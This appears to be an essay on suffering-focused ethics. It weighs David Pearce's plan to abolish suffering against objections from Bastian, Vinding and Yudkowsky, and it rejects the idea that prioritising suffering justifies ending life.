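The same calculation that supports treating depression can support leaving milder difficulties alone. Suppose 1,000 students each feel one unit of frustration over a hard problem, and half of them learn something worth 10 units by solving it. Giving everyone the answer would prevent 1,000 units of frustration, but also 5,000 units of learning. A teacher should still notice when a student has stopped learning and is just miserable.

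People can also want to keep a hardship that teaches them nothing. An elderly man's knees may ache after every afternoon in his garden. If his daughter has the garden paved over while he is away, she spares him the ache but takes away something he loves. She could instead offer him raised beds and a better painkiller, and let him decide when to stop.

### Pearce's plan to abolish suffering

The philosopher David Pearce wants to go much further than the daughter and end suffering in all humans and other animals. He published a manifesto for this project in 1995. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview marking the manifesto's thirtieth anniversary, covers how his views have changed. Pearce still hopes that genetic engineering can phase out "involuntary suffering", and argues that a pain-free life should be no more controversial than pain-free surgery.

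People would still need warnings, so Pearce proposes replacing pain with "gradients of bliss". Touching a hot stove might take someone from feeling wonderful to merely good, and they would pull their hand away to feel wonderful again. One of his examples is Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish schoolteacher who, Vinding reports, felt no pain after a normally very painful operation and has never been anxious or depressed. She has nevertheless led a normal life and is known for her kindness.

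Cameron is good evidence that such a life is possible, but we should be as careful with her story as with any survivor's. Yudkowsky's essay *Serious Stories* mentions that people born unable to feel pain have to keep checking themselves for cuts and burns. Someone with such a condition who died young from an unnoticed injury would never become a famous example of a happy life without pain. Pearce himself wants researchers to study people like Cameron for hidden drawbacks.

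The word "involuntary" suggests that people could keep any hardship they wanted. Pearce also says that raising someone's usual mood need not change their values or relationships, but he calls this "the homely story I tell a conservative audience". Elsewhere in the interview he says that "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired", which is hard to reconcile with letting people choose.

Pearce could answer that nobody consents to being born with the capacity for agony either. That is true, and it supports letting parents spare a child a painful genetic disease, but it is a much weaker argument for redesigning everyone. In any case, Pearce expects suffering to last for at least several more centuries, partly because not all parents will agree to edit their children's genes.

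Bastian, a psychologist who criticised Pearce's manifesto in 2018, doubts that endless pleasure is possible. He argues that people get used to pleasures, so life in a luxury resort would soon stop being enjoyable. He also thinks that pursuing happiness directly tends to defeat itself, because disappointment at not being happy makes people less happy, whereas disappointment at slow progress on a book may make them work harder.

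These are good objections to spending one's life chasing pleasure, but weaker ones to Pearce's plan. Pearce wants to change how people's brains work, so the way people adapt now doesn't settle how they would adapt afterwards. Also, people born cheerful needn't chase happiness. Bastian claims that we need contrast, and gradients of bliss would still include the contrast between good and better.

The paracetamol studies that Bastian describes are more worrying, because a genetic change aimed at pain might also dull pleasure. But results from one drug can't establish that every method would do so. Vinding also cites a review in which the philosopher Adam Shriver concludes that pleasure and pain are two different kinds of experience, not opposite ends of one scale. These studies are a good reason to test any such change carefully, and to make it reversible if possible.

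Vinding has a different reservation. Although he gives priority to reducing suffering, he thinks it could be dangerous to make humans unable to suffer while they are the only beings who can systematically reduce everyone else's suffering. He bases this on research in which adults who reported childhood trauma showed more empathy than others, especially if the trauma was severe, and on an experiment in which physical pain made people's moral judgements more sympathetic.

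This is a redemptive claim, so it needs the same checks as any other. Comparing adults with and without childhood trauma can't show that the trauma made anyone kinder. People who have overcome a hardship can also be harsh towards those who fail to overcome it. Even if Vinding is right, his argument is about what to change first in a whole species. It gives nobody a reason to leave a particular child in danger, and he says explicitly that human suffering is worth preventing.

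### If someone could remove everyone's pain

In *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines humans meeting aliens who want to end human suffering by altering human minds. The aliens are powerful and mean well, and they can't understand why humans let their children feel pain. In one of the story's two endings, humans sacrifice billions of people to keep the aliens away.

Keeping heartbreak and toothache hardly seems worth so many deaths. The aliens also have a point about children, who haven't consented to pain. But they would be making an enormous change to people who had refused it and whom they had known only briefly. A better offer might be to switch pain off by default and let adults switch it back on, provided the change did no other damage.

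In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky says Pearce is probably right that abolishing suffering is feasible, but he prefers a less drastic option he calls "the path of courage". It would remove only pain that destroys people, and make people harder to damage. There would still be broken legs and broken hearts, but "no broken people". Yudkowsky isn't sure anyone would want to stop there. Children who grew up without starvation or AIDS might find a broken heart unbearable and want to get rid of that too. They might be right to, and they would be better placed to judge than we are.

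The essay grew partly out of Yudkowsky's thoughts about AI. He had once pictured an AI as a genie that safely granted people's wishes, but he couldn't think of any story he would want to read about such a world. Later he took this as a hint that he wouldn't want to live in it. In Pearce and Joy, Pearce is concerned that an AI could fill the world with bliss or agony without understanding what it was doing, because he thinks digital computers can't have feelings. His concern depends on a theory of consciousness that he admits few people share. Even an AI that understood pain would have the usual reasons to ask people before removing it.

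### Whether giving priority to suffering favours ending lives

If preventing suffering matters so much, critics ask, wouldn't it be best to end all life painlessly? Pearce, a negative utilitarian, complains that nearly every discussion of his ethics leads to this question. He thinks it would have been better if life as we know it had never existed, but he doesn't want to destroy it.

Vinding first replies that most suffering-focused views also value other things. Mayerfeld says he is sure it would be wrong to seek to destroy sentient life, even painlessly. The philosopher Clark Wolf thinks that a duty not to kill can override the duty to relieve suffering. Daniel Breyer, a scholar of Buddhism, compares someone who wants to end suffering to a cancer doctor, who hasn't succeeded if the patient dies.

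People who think that only suffering matters need a different answer. Vinding argues that any attempt to end all life would probably fail and leave a more hostile world with more suffering. He adds that early deaths cause lasting grief. In one study he cites, bereaved parents had more symptoms of depression than other parents an average of 18 years after their child's death. A person who dies early also can't help anyone else.

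Vinding also points out that classical utilitarianism could in theory require something equally disturbing, killing people and replacing them with happier ones. This is a fair reply to a classical utilitarian, but someone who rejects both views can accept it without changing their mind.

The practical replies are good reasons not to act on the conclusion, but they make the value of a life depend on its effects. Vinding concedes that if we ignore effects on others, a view that gives extreme suffering overriding weight counts staying alive as bad, because staying alive always carries some risk of such suffering. This seems a strong reason to prefer a view on which people's lives also matter for their own sake. Caring about someone ordinarily includes valuing their life in this way. Ruth wants her brother to live without depression, and his death would not give either of them any part of that.

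### Why rest and enjoyment still matter

Even people who think that only suffering matters have practical reasons to make room for music, friends and holidays. A nurse who never rests may burn out after three years and be unable to help the patients she would have had over the next thirty. Close friends prevent loneliness and may notice early when something is wrong. People also pick up useful skills and learn to understand others through games, novels and conversation, often without planning to. Someone who kept asking how an evening out would reduce suffering would probably enjoy it less and learn less from it.

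So a nurse with such a view might live much like a colleague who thinks that joy is good in itself. They would disagree only about enjoyment that prevents no suffering, which Vinding thinks is very rare. But suppose a dying patient is comfortable and content, and wouldn't miss anything if the room stayed quiet. The colleague still has a reason to put on the patient's favourite song. The nurse doesn't, unless it would do her or someone else some good later. Most people would put the song on just because the patient would enjoy it.
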